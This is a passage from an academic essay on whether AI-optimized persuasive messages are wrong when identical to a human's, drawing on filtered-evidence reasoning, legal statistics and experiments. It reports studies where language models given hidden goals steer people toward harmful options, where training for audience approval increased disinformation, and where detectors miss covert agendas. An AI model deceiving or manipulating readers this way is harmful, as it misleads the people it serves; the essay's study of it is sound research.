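The insurance example contains no discrepancy, because the adviser, who wanted to show the tenant why she might need a policy, wrote the same 60 words that the system selected. The system's message therefore passes the test even though it is objectionable under Klenk's definition. He offers the test as an initial idea, so one miss doesn't refute the definition. But in practice the test is based on content. It compares one text with another, so two identical notes must get the same result, and better information about what an ideal sender would write wouldn't change that. If a sender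 who wanted to reveal reasons would have mentioned the price of a policy, both notes fail, including the adviser's sincere one.

A critic could repair this reply by comparing how the two senders treat many tenants. Suppose the service has 100 tenants on its list, 30 of whom are already insured or own very little. The adviser, who looks at each case, sends the letter only to the other 70, while the service sends it to all 100. The 30 extra letters are good evidence that the service is indifferent to its tenants' reasons. But the tenant in the example is one of the 70. The extra letters show her that the service would have written to her even if she hadn't needed insurance, which weakens its letter as evidence that she does need it, but they don't show that writing to her was wrong.

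Another of Klenk's examples seems to bear directly on identical messages. Someone who says "you promised to give it to me!" could be exploiting the listener's guilt or just having an ordinary conversation with a friend. Klenk infers that software that analyzes only wording is unlikely to identify manipulation reliably, and that we have to consider the motive behind the words or their origin.

The example shows that wording isn't enough, but content-based theorists already agree, since they also consider the setting and the effect. It matters to them whether there was a promise, how long ago it was made, and whether the listener tends to give in when she feels guilty. To test their view, the example would have to keep all of this fixed. Imagine two brothers whose father has promised each of them his old bicycle, in separate conversations that he has since forgotten. Both say the sentence to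 him in the same tone, and both make him feel equally guilty. One brother is reminding him of a promise, while the other would have invented a promise if there hadn't been one. Many people would think worse of the second brother. It is much less clear that he treated his father worse, since he only asked his father to do what he had promised.

### Whether the reply judges only the sender

The case of the brothers raises the obvious objection that a disposition belongs to the person who has it. An objector who has already separated the act from the sender can agree that the service is an untrustworthy correspondent and still hold that sending this letter was permissible.

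In his chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, Klenk gives an example in which origin seems to spoil even a true belief. Iago tricks Othello into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful. Suppose that, unknown to Iago, she had been. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. That seems right, but Iago planted the evidence, so Othello would believe the truth on worthless grounds. The tenant, however, relies on her own sum, and nobody tampered with the total.

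Critics have a stronger example in a case where the grounds are sound. Imagine a doctor who prescribes whichever drug pays him the highest commission. Today that drug happens to be the right one for his patient, and she recovers as she would have under a conscientious doctor. She still seems to have a complaint when she learns how he chose it. She went to him so that he would choose a treatment based on her illness, and he didn't. Her complaint is like that of a guilty defendant whose jury convicted him by tossing a coin.

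The critic can now point to something the tenant might be owed. If a housing service presents its letters as advice, tenants can fairly expect it to have considered whether the advice suits them. Only the adviser did this. On this version of the reply, the system's disposition matters because it kept the service from considering whether the advice suited the tenant, and the service's character is irrelevant.

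The complaint is real, but it depends on the sender's role. A shop that sells umbrellas hasn't promised to consider whether each passer-by needs one, and neither has an insurer that sends out a leaflet. The complaint also has little to do with optimization.

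## The reply from the statistics of optimized messages

A critic can argue against optimization itself by pointing to its effect across many messages. If choosing notes by how many sign-ups they get tends to favour misleading ones, then a note's selection is a reason to suspect that it misleads, whoever sent it and whatever the sender knew or wanted.

### How selection changes the share of flawed notes

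A flaw in a note is material if a sensible reader would decide differently without it. A false claim about the law is material, and silence about a large excess may be too. In an example with invented numbers, a language model writes 10,000 insurance notes, and 10 percent of them have a hidden material flaw. The service tests the notes in batches and keeps the winners. Flawed notes win 3 percent of the time, because exaggeration persuades readers, and sound notes win 1 percent of the time. So 30 of the 1,000 flawed notes and 90 of the 9,000 sound ones win. Of these 120 winners, 25 percent are flawed.

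If we swap the two win rates, only 10 flawed notes win, along with 270 sound ones. About 3.6 percent of the winners are then flawed, so selection has made the notes safer. This could happen if tenants were good at noticing problems with an offer. If both kinds won equally often, the share would stay at 10 percent.

Only the ratio between the win rates matters:

odds that a winner is flawed = odds that a candidate is flawed × (win rate of flawed notes ÷ win rate of sound notes)

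In the first case, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent. A second round of testing with the same ratio would bring the odds to 1 to 1, so half of the surviving notes would be flawed. Several stages of selection can therefore do more damage than one, as when a trained model writes an advertisement and a delivery system then favours the version that gets the most clicks.

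The reply rests on the empirical premise that flawed messages win more often than sound ones. Measuring a message's effect doesn't guarantee this, and the premise may hold for one measure but not another. A note that hides a policy's excess does well when messages are judged by sign-ups, but it might do badly if they were judged by how many policies tenants have kept for a year without complaining. Experiments are needed to find out how often real optimized messages are flawed.

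### The same claim from an adviser and from a system

The figure of 25 percent describes winners in general, whereas the identical-message objection concerns one particular set of words. The system picked those words because of how other tenants reacted to them, and it would have picked them whether or not this tenant's landlord had insured her belongings. Once she has taken the whole text into account, the fact that the system picked it tells her nothing more about whether its claim is true:

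P(claim is true | text, system picked it) = P(claim is true | text)

The equation assumes that selection depends only on the text. It would fail if many of the test tenants had looked up their landlords' policies before buying. False notes would then have sold fewer policies, so a note's winning would be some evidence that it was true.

It also assumes that the tenant notices everything relevant in the text, which few readers do. She may not notice that "buy a policy" sounds like an order. If she then learned that the note had beaten 999 others, she might suspect that its wording was affecting people in a way she had missed. But the adviser's note has the same wording, so anyone who knows they match should become equally suspicious of both. The statistic distinguishes the notes only for a tenant who has one of them, doesn't know the other exists, and has to treat hers as a typical product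 of its source.

The same message can still be stronger evidence for its claim from one sender than from another. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as how many times more likely the sender would be to send the message if its claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the tenant has no idea whether her landlord's insurance covers her belongings, so she starts at even odds. The adviser usually looks up the policy, and would send the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, a ratio of 8. Her message raises the tenant's odds to 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. The system would send the claim with probability 0.5 either way, a ratio of 1, so its letter leaves the tenant at 50 percent.

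A tenant who wrongly assumes that an adviser stands behind the system's letter will be 89 percent confident when she should be 50 percent confident. The gap is smaller for claims that were likely to begin with. Landlords' insurance usually excludes tenants' belongings, so a better-informed tenant might start out 90 percent confident. The adviser's letter would raise her confidence to nearly 99 percent, and the system's would leave it at 90 percent.

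The adviser's advantage comes from checking, not from the absence of optimization. If she never looked anything up, her likelihood ratio would also be 1. The service could check every candidate against the landlord's policy before counting sign-ups. If its system then sent the claim with probability 0.5 when it was true and 0.01 when it was false, the ratio would be 50, and the tenant could rely on the optimized letter more than on the adviser's.

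### Filtered evidence

In *The Bottom Line*, one of a series of essays on how to respond to evidence that somebody has selected, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes two people writing about which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines both boxes and writes a conclusion that depends on what she finds. A clever arguer writes the conclusion that the higher bidder has paid for. Yudkowsky points out that even if the two conclusions sound alike when read aloud, only the inquirer's is evidence about where the diamond is, because the arguer's depends only on the bids.

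Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both biases equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

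The same true sentence can support very different conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If she had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they turned out to be, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the chance that it does is 89 percent. If she always names three heads at random when there are at least three, the chance is about 59 percent. If she reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance falls to about 6 percent.

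So the history of a message can greatly affect what its reader should believe, and an objector would be wrong to deny this. But the three speakers follow different rules, and a listener can correct for a rule she knows about. A speaker who reports every head doesn't mislead anyone who knows her rule. In a comment under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked which filters are typical of doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers. The tenant faces this problem in practice, since she has to guess the housing service's rule from what she knows about housing services.

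Filtering can also count against the speaker's conclusion. Yudkowsky explained in another comment that a listener's confidence should rise as a clever arguer produces more points, and drop sharply when he stops, because he evidently has no more. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a page on Gwern.net, treats arguments as data points and reaches a similar result. A reader who knows she is seeing the best available argument for a claim can reasonably become less confident in the claim if the argument is weaker than she expected. The tenant should be careful about reasoning this way, though. A 60-word note stops when the space runs out, so its end doesn't show that there are no more arguments for insurance. The system also kept the note that sold the most insurance, and one with better reasons may have lost because it was dull.

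Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea to dismiss whatever one dislikes. One could say "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it" about almost any argument, since nearly everyone who argues selects which points to present. His advice depends on what the listener already knows. Someone familiar with a dispute has probably heard the best points on her own side, so she has no reason to suppose that a filtered argument conceals new ones, and she has to deal with the facts it contains. Someone hearing about the subject for the first time, from only one side, should be more careful. A tenant who has never thought about insurance should therefore be more careful with either note, because the adviser also wrote to persuade her.

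### What a reader can check for herself

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky explains when a listener can stop thinking about the source. In his example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a 14-year-old delinquent. If each only asserts something surprising about rocks, it makes sense to believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, a listener who can follow the arguments should give Barry at most a small advantage.

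The explanation is a pattern in probability called screening off, in which one known fact makes another uninformative. Yudkowsky imagines a sprinkler that runs during 10 percent of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Expert opinion is connected to the truth in a similar way, through the arguments and evidence that lead experts to their views. In an ideal case, therefore,

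P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once the tenant has done the sum herself, the source of that part of her note no longer affects how confident she should be in it. For the claim about her landlord's insurance, partial evidence narrows the gap between the two senders but doesn't close it. Suppose her landlord says he doesn't think his policy covers her things, and that he would be four times as likely to say this if the claim were true as if it were false. If his answer is independent of anything the adviser looked up, a tenant with the adviser's letter goes from 89 percent confidence in the claim to 97 percent, and a tenant with the system's letter goes from 50 percent to 80 percent. The gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 17, and a clear clause in the policy would nearly close it.

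Yudkowsky concedes that the ideal case is rare. A good authority is more likely to know about any contrary evidence, and a listener can't make up for this by studying only the evidence the speaker considered. Judging a single step of an argument may take years of experience. One reader commented that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them, and Yudkowsky agreed. Another, writing many years later, thought that audiences often overestimate their ability to follow a technical argument, and that popular cranks exploit this. These are reasons for the tenant to give the source some weight even after doing the sum, and so to rely more on the adviser's copy, but they don't make that copy more acceptable to send.

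### When senders choose their evidence

Economists have studied how far readers can protect themselves when they know that a sender is selecting what to show. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can leave out some of their data and a reader who can't verify what is missing or how much data there was. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that things are better than they are, then show enough data that looks as honest data would if the claim were true. An insurer with a mediocre record and 10,000 customer reviews could therefore publish the same 100 reviews as an insurer with an excellent record and 200 reviews. A reader who understands the strategy will discount both, so the better insurer loses some of the credit it deserves.

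In this model, more data help a sender persuade even if the data have no other value. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* suggests that senders may therefore collect too much when data are cheap. Generating and testing 1,000 notes is now cheap, so the tenant has reason to be more sceptical of winning notes than when each test needed a printer and a stamp.

Readers may not be sceptical enough. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites recent evidence that people correct only partly for selection. It also describes a more encouraging 1996 result by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi. In their model, a jury naively treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, but each side searches for evidence that helps it. When both sides produce some, the jury reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. The tenant has no such protection, because nobody writes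 to her to argue against insurance.

Selection can even hurt the sender. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who picks one proposal from a basket and offers it to a responder, who can only partly tell whether it would benefit or harm her. If she is bad enough at telling, both do better when the proposal is picked at random than when the proposer picks it. The proposer may gain by committing to stay ignorant of what is in the basket, or by teaching the responder to recognize a good proposal. Similarly, if tenants grew so suspicious of tested letters that they threw them all away, the housing service could sell more policies by giving up its tests, or by showing tenants how to check what it sends. The service would then have a self-interested reason to change its method, even if every letter so far had been harmless.

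### Verdicts based on bare statistics

A critic might accept all of this and still condemn the selected message because it belongs to a bad group. But in the example, someone who condemned every winner as misleading would be wrong about the 75 percent that are sound. Raising the share of flawed notes wouldn't remove the difficulty, as a long debate about legal proof shows.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose pilot example supported the objection earlier, describes two cases. In the first, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road. She can't see its colour, but six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. A civil court requires only that a claim be more probable than not, and 60 percent seems to meet that standard, yet most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay. In the second, Tice and Simonson independently fire at Summers, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five.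 One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice fired it is 95 percent, but convicting him of murder on that basis also seems wrong.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the case lacks evidence with the right causal connection to the alleged fact. Testimony that the taxi looked red would supply it, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. So would news that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, because the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis in town neither explains the accident nor results from it. A jury that relied on that share would be right only by luck, and Thomson is quite sympathetic to the view that this makes the verdict unjust.

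A note's victory in a contest is somewhat more causally connected to its flaws than the number of red taxis is to the accident. If flaws make notes win more often, a flaw could help explain why this note won. But the count would have been the same if the note had won by being clear, so the victory alone is weak evidence for either explanation. Interviews with the buyers would show which one is right.

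Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the discomfort by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it if it were false. In their example, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten have bought tickets. A court that convicts John of gatecrashing on this basis alone will almost certainly be right, but it would also have convicted him if he had been one of the ten. A video of him climbing the fence would be different, because it wouldn't exist if he had bought a ticket. A critic who condemns every optimized message is in the same position as the court, since she would condemn the insurance note even if nothing were wrong with it.

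The critic has a weaker case against the note than the prosecution has against John. We know what the note contains, and by stipulation it is true and useful to this tenant. Condemning it as misleading because other winning messages mislead would be like convicting a spectator who is holding up his ticket.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should reject statistics merely because statistics can't provide knowledge. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism, a charge they develop in the later paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. Their own reason for caution about statistics is practical and extends an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If a court will convict John because of what the rest of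 the crowd did, he might as well climb the fence, since buying a ticket will hardly change his chance of punishment.

The same reasoning applies to a critic or regulator who condemns all optimized messages alike. The service could pay someone to check its winning note against the landlord's policy, but it would gain nothing if everyone would condemn the note anyway. If they judged each message by what it contains, the service would have a reason to check.

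### Caution, rules and condemnation

Statistics can justify a precaution without justifying blame. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a doubtful record, which is sensible even though today's sandwich may be fine. The tenant can treat a winning note the same way, without accusing anyone. Suppose a flawed note would lead her to spend £120 on a policy she doesn't need. If 25 percent of winning notes are flawed, acting on one without checking costs her £30 on average, and it is well worth phoning her landlord first. If 3.6 percent are flawed, the average cost is about £4, and she may reasonably not bother.

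Statistics can also justify a rule about the process. If the service sends a different winning note to each of 100,000 tenants and 25 percent of the notes are flawed, about 25,000 tenants receive a misleading one, compared with about 10,000 without the selection. A regulator could reasonably require services to check the winning notes before sending them, even though most would pass. The objection about incentives doesn't apply here. John can't change what the rest of the crowd does, but the service can lower its share of flawed notes by changing the measure or adding a check, so judging the process by its results gives the service a reason to improve it.

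A critic who wants more than a rule can say that the service wronged the tenant by exposing her to the risk. A patient can complain about a surgeon who operates without washing his hands, even if no infection follows. Likewise, if the service sent a winning message without reading it, knowing that 25 percent of winners mislead people, this tenant could complain that it gambled with her money, even though she was lucky. I think this is the best use of the statistics, because it explains how a harmless letter could still have wronged its reader.

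An argument of Thomson's supports this complaint. Andrew tosses a coin and, because of how it lands, tells Boris that he knows something is true. He is aware that Boris will lose money if he relies on it and it is false. Thomson thinks Andrew acts wrongly even if it turns out to be true, because he invited Boris to rely on him without any grounds. The more Boris stands to lose, the surer Andrew should be. The insurance note doesn't include the words "we know", but it states flatly what the landlord's policy covers, and it comes from a service that people go to for advice. It could have said "landlords' insurance usually covers only the building", which would have required less checking.

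But the complaint is about an unchecked risk, and optimization is only one way of creating it. An adviser with a poor memory who knows she gets a quarter of her letters wrong exposes her tenants to the same risk. A service that checks the winning note against the landlord's policy has removed most of the risk, even though the note it sends is just as optimized. The statistics therefore do not refute the modest version of the objection. They support condemning a sender who runs a dangerous process without safeguards, and they make optimization a good reason to ask whether the safeguards exist.

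### Why detectors cannot settle the matter

A regulator can't avoid these questions by using software that reads only the text to find bad messages. Such software can't tell the selected message from the adviser's, because both are the same 60 words. It could at most look for features that are common in misleading messages, and even then, rare cases are a problem.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well language models detect hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas in a model's output. Their ten categories include unearned authority, emotional manipulation and covert selling. They set up two small models to show each behaviour when a prompt touched on certain topics and to answer normally otherwise, then collected responses to 4,000 prompts, half of which touched on those topics. Ten larger models judged the responses. When the instructions described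 the behaviour to look for, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean responses on average and missed 12 percent of those that showed the behaviour. Without a description, it wrongly flagged 19 percent and missed 20 percent, while the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10 percent and missed 27 percent.

These error rates look tolerable when half of the responses are bad. The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, also depends on how common bad messages are:

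precision = (share of bad messages caught × prevalence) ÷ (share of bad messages caught × prevalence + share of clean messages flagged × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this formula to 10,000 messages and a detector with GPT-4.1's lower error rates.

| Share of messages that are bad | Bad messages flagged | Clean messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4,400 | 500 | 90 percent |
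| 25 percent | 2,200 | 750 | 75 percent |
| 5 percent | 440 | 950 | 32 percent |
| 1 percent | 88 | 990 | 8 percent |

A detector this good would be useful if 25 percent of winning notes were flawed, but if only 1 percent were, more than nine out of ten of the notes it flagged would be sound. Srivastav and colleagues add that their test was easy, with obvious examples and single replies, and they expect detection to be harder in real use. They conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the European Union's, are difficult to enforce by detection alone.

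Their labelling method also illustrates the identical-message problem. They counted a response as bad if their set-up had induced the behaviour. If an induced response and a normal one to the same prompt had matched word for word, a judge that gave both the same answer would have been wrong about one of them, however capable it was.

A regulator therefore needs the sender's records, such as the record of model, prompt and output that Tarsney proposes, to find out whether a system picked a note. She can find out whether the process is dangerous by having someone check a random sample of winning notes against the facts. In a sample of 200, she should expect about 50 flawed notes if 25 percent of winning notes are flawed, and about seven if 3.6 percent are.

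## What experiments show about optimized messages and about judgments of origin

The figures of 25 percent and 3.6 percent come from invented win rates. To measure real ones, researchers have to compare messages by their effect on readers and then check the winners for flaws. Two groups have done something close to this with language models. Flaws usually became more common, though mostly by less than in the invented example, and in a few cases became rarer.

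### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose reward model chose among 12 candidate replies, also checked whether the models' claims were accurate. In their three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group who had no such chat. A model with web search judged the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

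The cleanest comparison used small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some participants received the model's ordinary replies, and others received replies picked by the reward model. Using the reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. This is the same kind of selection as in the insurance example, and it made the messages slightly worse.

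Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the two models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This is also optimization, because someone chose those conversations for their effect. This time the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, perhaps because the examples were more accurate than what the models would have written themselves. So training on successful messages doesn't have to make a model less truthful, although here it hardly changed how persuasive the models were.

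Using the reward model to pick replies seems to have reduced accuracy as a side effect of adding more information. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the reward model's choices added about one claim per conversation. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62 percent of its claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions.

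When the researchers told the large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood by itself didn't seem to help. If this also holds for insurance notes, the service could correct the errors in its winning notes without losing many sign-ups.

The errors can still add up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that in the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personalization and training, a conversation contained about 22 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. But selection was only one part of that combination, so it can't account for all the errors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive and much less accurate than the August 2024 version, but we can't attribute that to selection because OpenAI has not disclosed what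 it changed in the training.

These results all compare one population of replies with another. They support the critic's suspicion that selection can favour flawed messages, at least in political chats. The result might be different for a single note, since 60 words leave less room for many claims.

### Training a model to win an audience

The other group, El and Zou (2025), trained the writer instead of picking from its replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of 20 fictional people played by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The audience compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event, and El and Zou trained the model on the one that most of the audience preferred.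 In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for flaws, such as claims that the product description didn't support.

The table gives the results for the second version. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and flaw | Model | Trained model's win rate | Flawed messages before training | Flawed messages after training |
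|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0 percent | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9 percent | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
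| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4 percent | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. A trained model's post said 80 people had died in a bombing, when the news article reported at least 78 deaths. In another example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

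El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. With these included, flaws increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and flaw. But populist rhetoric doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, so a critic can't treat every increase as a rise in misleading messages.

The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which became rarer even though the audience slightly preferred the trained model. So selection can also remove flaws, as the earlier formula allows. Both models wrote about the same kind of news for the same kind of audience, but training moved their disinformation rates in opposite directions, to 4.8 and 5.5 percent. The rates may have ended up fairly close because of how much invention this audience rewards, but with only two models it could be a coincidence.

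Some of the increases are also tiny. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number with misrepresentations rose from about nine to 13, which could easily be chance. The trained model hardly sold better than the untrained one. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3 percent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent.

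In one test, real people agreed with the simulated audience that Llama wrote more persuasively after training. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one written before training and one after, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The critic needs to know whether descriptions with false claims did better than accurate ones, which can't be determined from that total.

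Like the political chats, these experiments compare groups of messages. El and Zou gave the trained and untrained models the same product descriptions, then judged the pitches each model wrote, which could differ. If both models had written the same accurate pitch, the results would give no reason to object to the trained model's version.

### Manipulative cues and hidden goals

A message with no false claims can still be flawed, for example if it persuades by making its reader feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such tactics help a model persuade people. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting a participant to support a policy, prefer an investment fund or choose a nutritional supplement. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone.

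The researchers counted cues only in the chats about public policy. There, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. But the two conditions didn't differ significantly in how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

The results were less consistent for the other topics. In finance, the instructions to manipulate strengthened the existing leanings of more people, but didn't lead significantly more people to switch sides or stake money. In health, they did lead more people to switch sides.

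In the policy chats, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs, whereas maligning other people and sowing doubt about the participant's environment were associated with more. If fear puts readers off, a system that selects messages for their effect would tend to discard frightening ones and keep those that attack opponents. But these are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

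Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, likewise separated a manipulative goal from manipulative tactics. Their 233 participants considered imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and discussed them with one of three AI agents. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering participants towards a harmful option. The third had a similar hidden goal and a set of psychological strategies.

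In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the agent that had only the goal, 59.6 percent with the agent that also had strategies, and 28.3 percent with the helpful agent. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 percent. The abstract gives different financial figures for the goal-only and helpful agents, 62.3 and 35.8 percent, but the pattern is the same.

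The strategies may still have made some difference, since an experiment with 233 people in six groups could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants' ratings of the options also shifted more with the strategies in the financial problems, though less in the emotional ones.

These results suggest that a bad goal can do damage even without a list of manipulative tactics, which critics who judge a message by its sender's aim might welcome. But Sabour and colleagues designed the goal to conflict with the participants' interests, and a housing service that wants to sell policies is not in conflict with a tenant who needs one. The agents also influenced people through what they wrote, and agents with different goals wrote different things. The experiment gives people a good reason to ask about an AI adviser's goal, but no reason to reject a reply that the helpful agent would also have given.

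Neither of these experiments tested optimized messages, since the researchers varied a model's instructions instead of selecting its replies for their effect. Contests between people and machines are even less relevant to the objection, because an AI system might win by drawing on more information or writing faster, whether or not anyone selected its messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, compares AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

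### The same words under different labels

The objection concerns one text with two histories. Researchers come closer to that case when they keep the words fixed and vary what they tell readers about the source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read one of four messages by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

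The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. They raised it by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so there may be no difference. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

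Most participants believed the label they saw (94.6 percent for the AI label and 89.3 percent for the human label). When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who didn't, the gap between the two labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of three points, so it could have missed a smaller negative effect of the AI label.

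One complaint against the selected message is that the service may be exploiting the tenant's belief that somebody chose the words to inform her. The service gains from that mistaken belief only if the truth would have made her less willing to act. For most participants in this experiment, the truth about who wrote the text made little or no difference. If tenants reacted the same way, the service would lose almost nothing by disclosing its methods and would have little justification for hiding them.

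That is only a guess, because learning that an AI wrote a note is different from learning that a service kept it because it sold the most policies. From the second fact, readers learn something about the sender's priorities, which might put off those who don't mind the first. The labels in the experiment also described the author as an expert in both cases, so participants had little reason to trust one version less than the other.

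Other experiments have found stronger reactions to AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. In a third, labels made little difference when the messages matched the recipients' personalities.

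Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Someone can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their mind after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match the messages' effects on them, so they measured support for the policies directly. Trust differs from both, since some people doubted the AI's competence but would still have used its advice.

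Asking people how accurate a message is, or whether they would share it, doesn't show whether they think it was legitimate to choose or send it as the sender did. A tenant could distrust an AI-written leaflet and still think it was acceptable to send her one. She could also find a note convincing but resent how the service chose it.

Researchers could measure reactions to optimization itself by showing every participant the 60-word insurance note. They would tell one group that an adviser wrote it to inform tenants, and another that a system picked it from 1,000 candidates because it brought in the most sign-ups. They could tell a third group that the system picked it because tenants understood it best, which would separate a dislike of sales targets from a dislike of testing. Half of each group would also learn that an adviser had checked the facts. Participants would then say separately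 whether they would buy a policy, whether they trusted the service, and whether sending the note was acceptable. These questions remain open because the labelling experiments described above varied who had written the words, not why someone had chosen them.

### Objections to running a test

Perhaps people dislike the testing itself. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of precautions against infection. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's ID badge, others that the director put them up on posters, and the rest that the director ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. On a 1-to-5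 scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

The same pattern appeared, usually more weakly, for policies on subjects such as genetic testing, self-driving cars and help for the very poor, but not for basic income. Meyer and colleagues call it the A/B effect, after A/B tests, in which an organization tries two options on different people to see which works better.

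Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Experimentation Aversion* that such results don't necessarily show a dislike of experiments. Suppose 30 percent of people can't digest dairy and another 30 percent are allergic to peanuts. If a host serves everyone a dairy dessert, 30 percent will object, and 30 percent will object to a peanut dessert too. If the host hands out the desserts at random, 60 percent have reason to object, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

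One scenario in Meyer and colleagues' research concerned ways of encouraging employees to join a retirement plan. Each of the two policies drew objections from 19.4 percent of participants, and an experiment containing both drew objections from 36.8 percent. If different people objected to the two policies, up to 38.8 percent would have had a reason to object to the experiment.

Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies, which they did for seven of the nine scenarios. On average, the experiment scored 3.48 and the policy a person liked less scored 3.44, so there was no sign of extra hostility to experiments. In their earlier research, in which the same people rated both policies, they had also found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than its worst policy.

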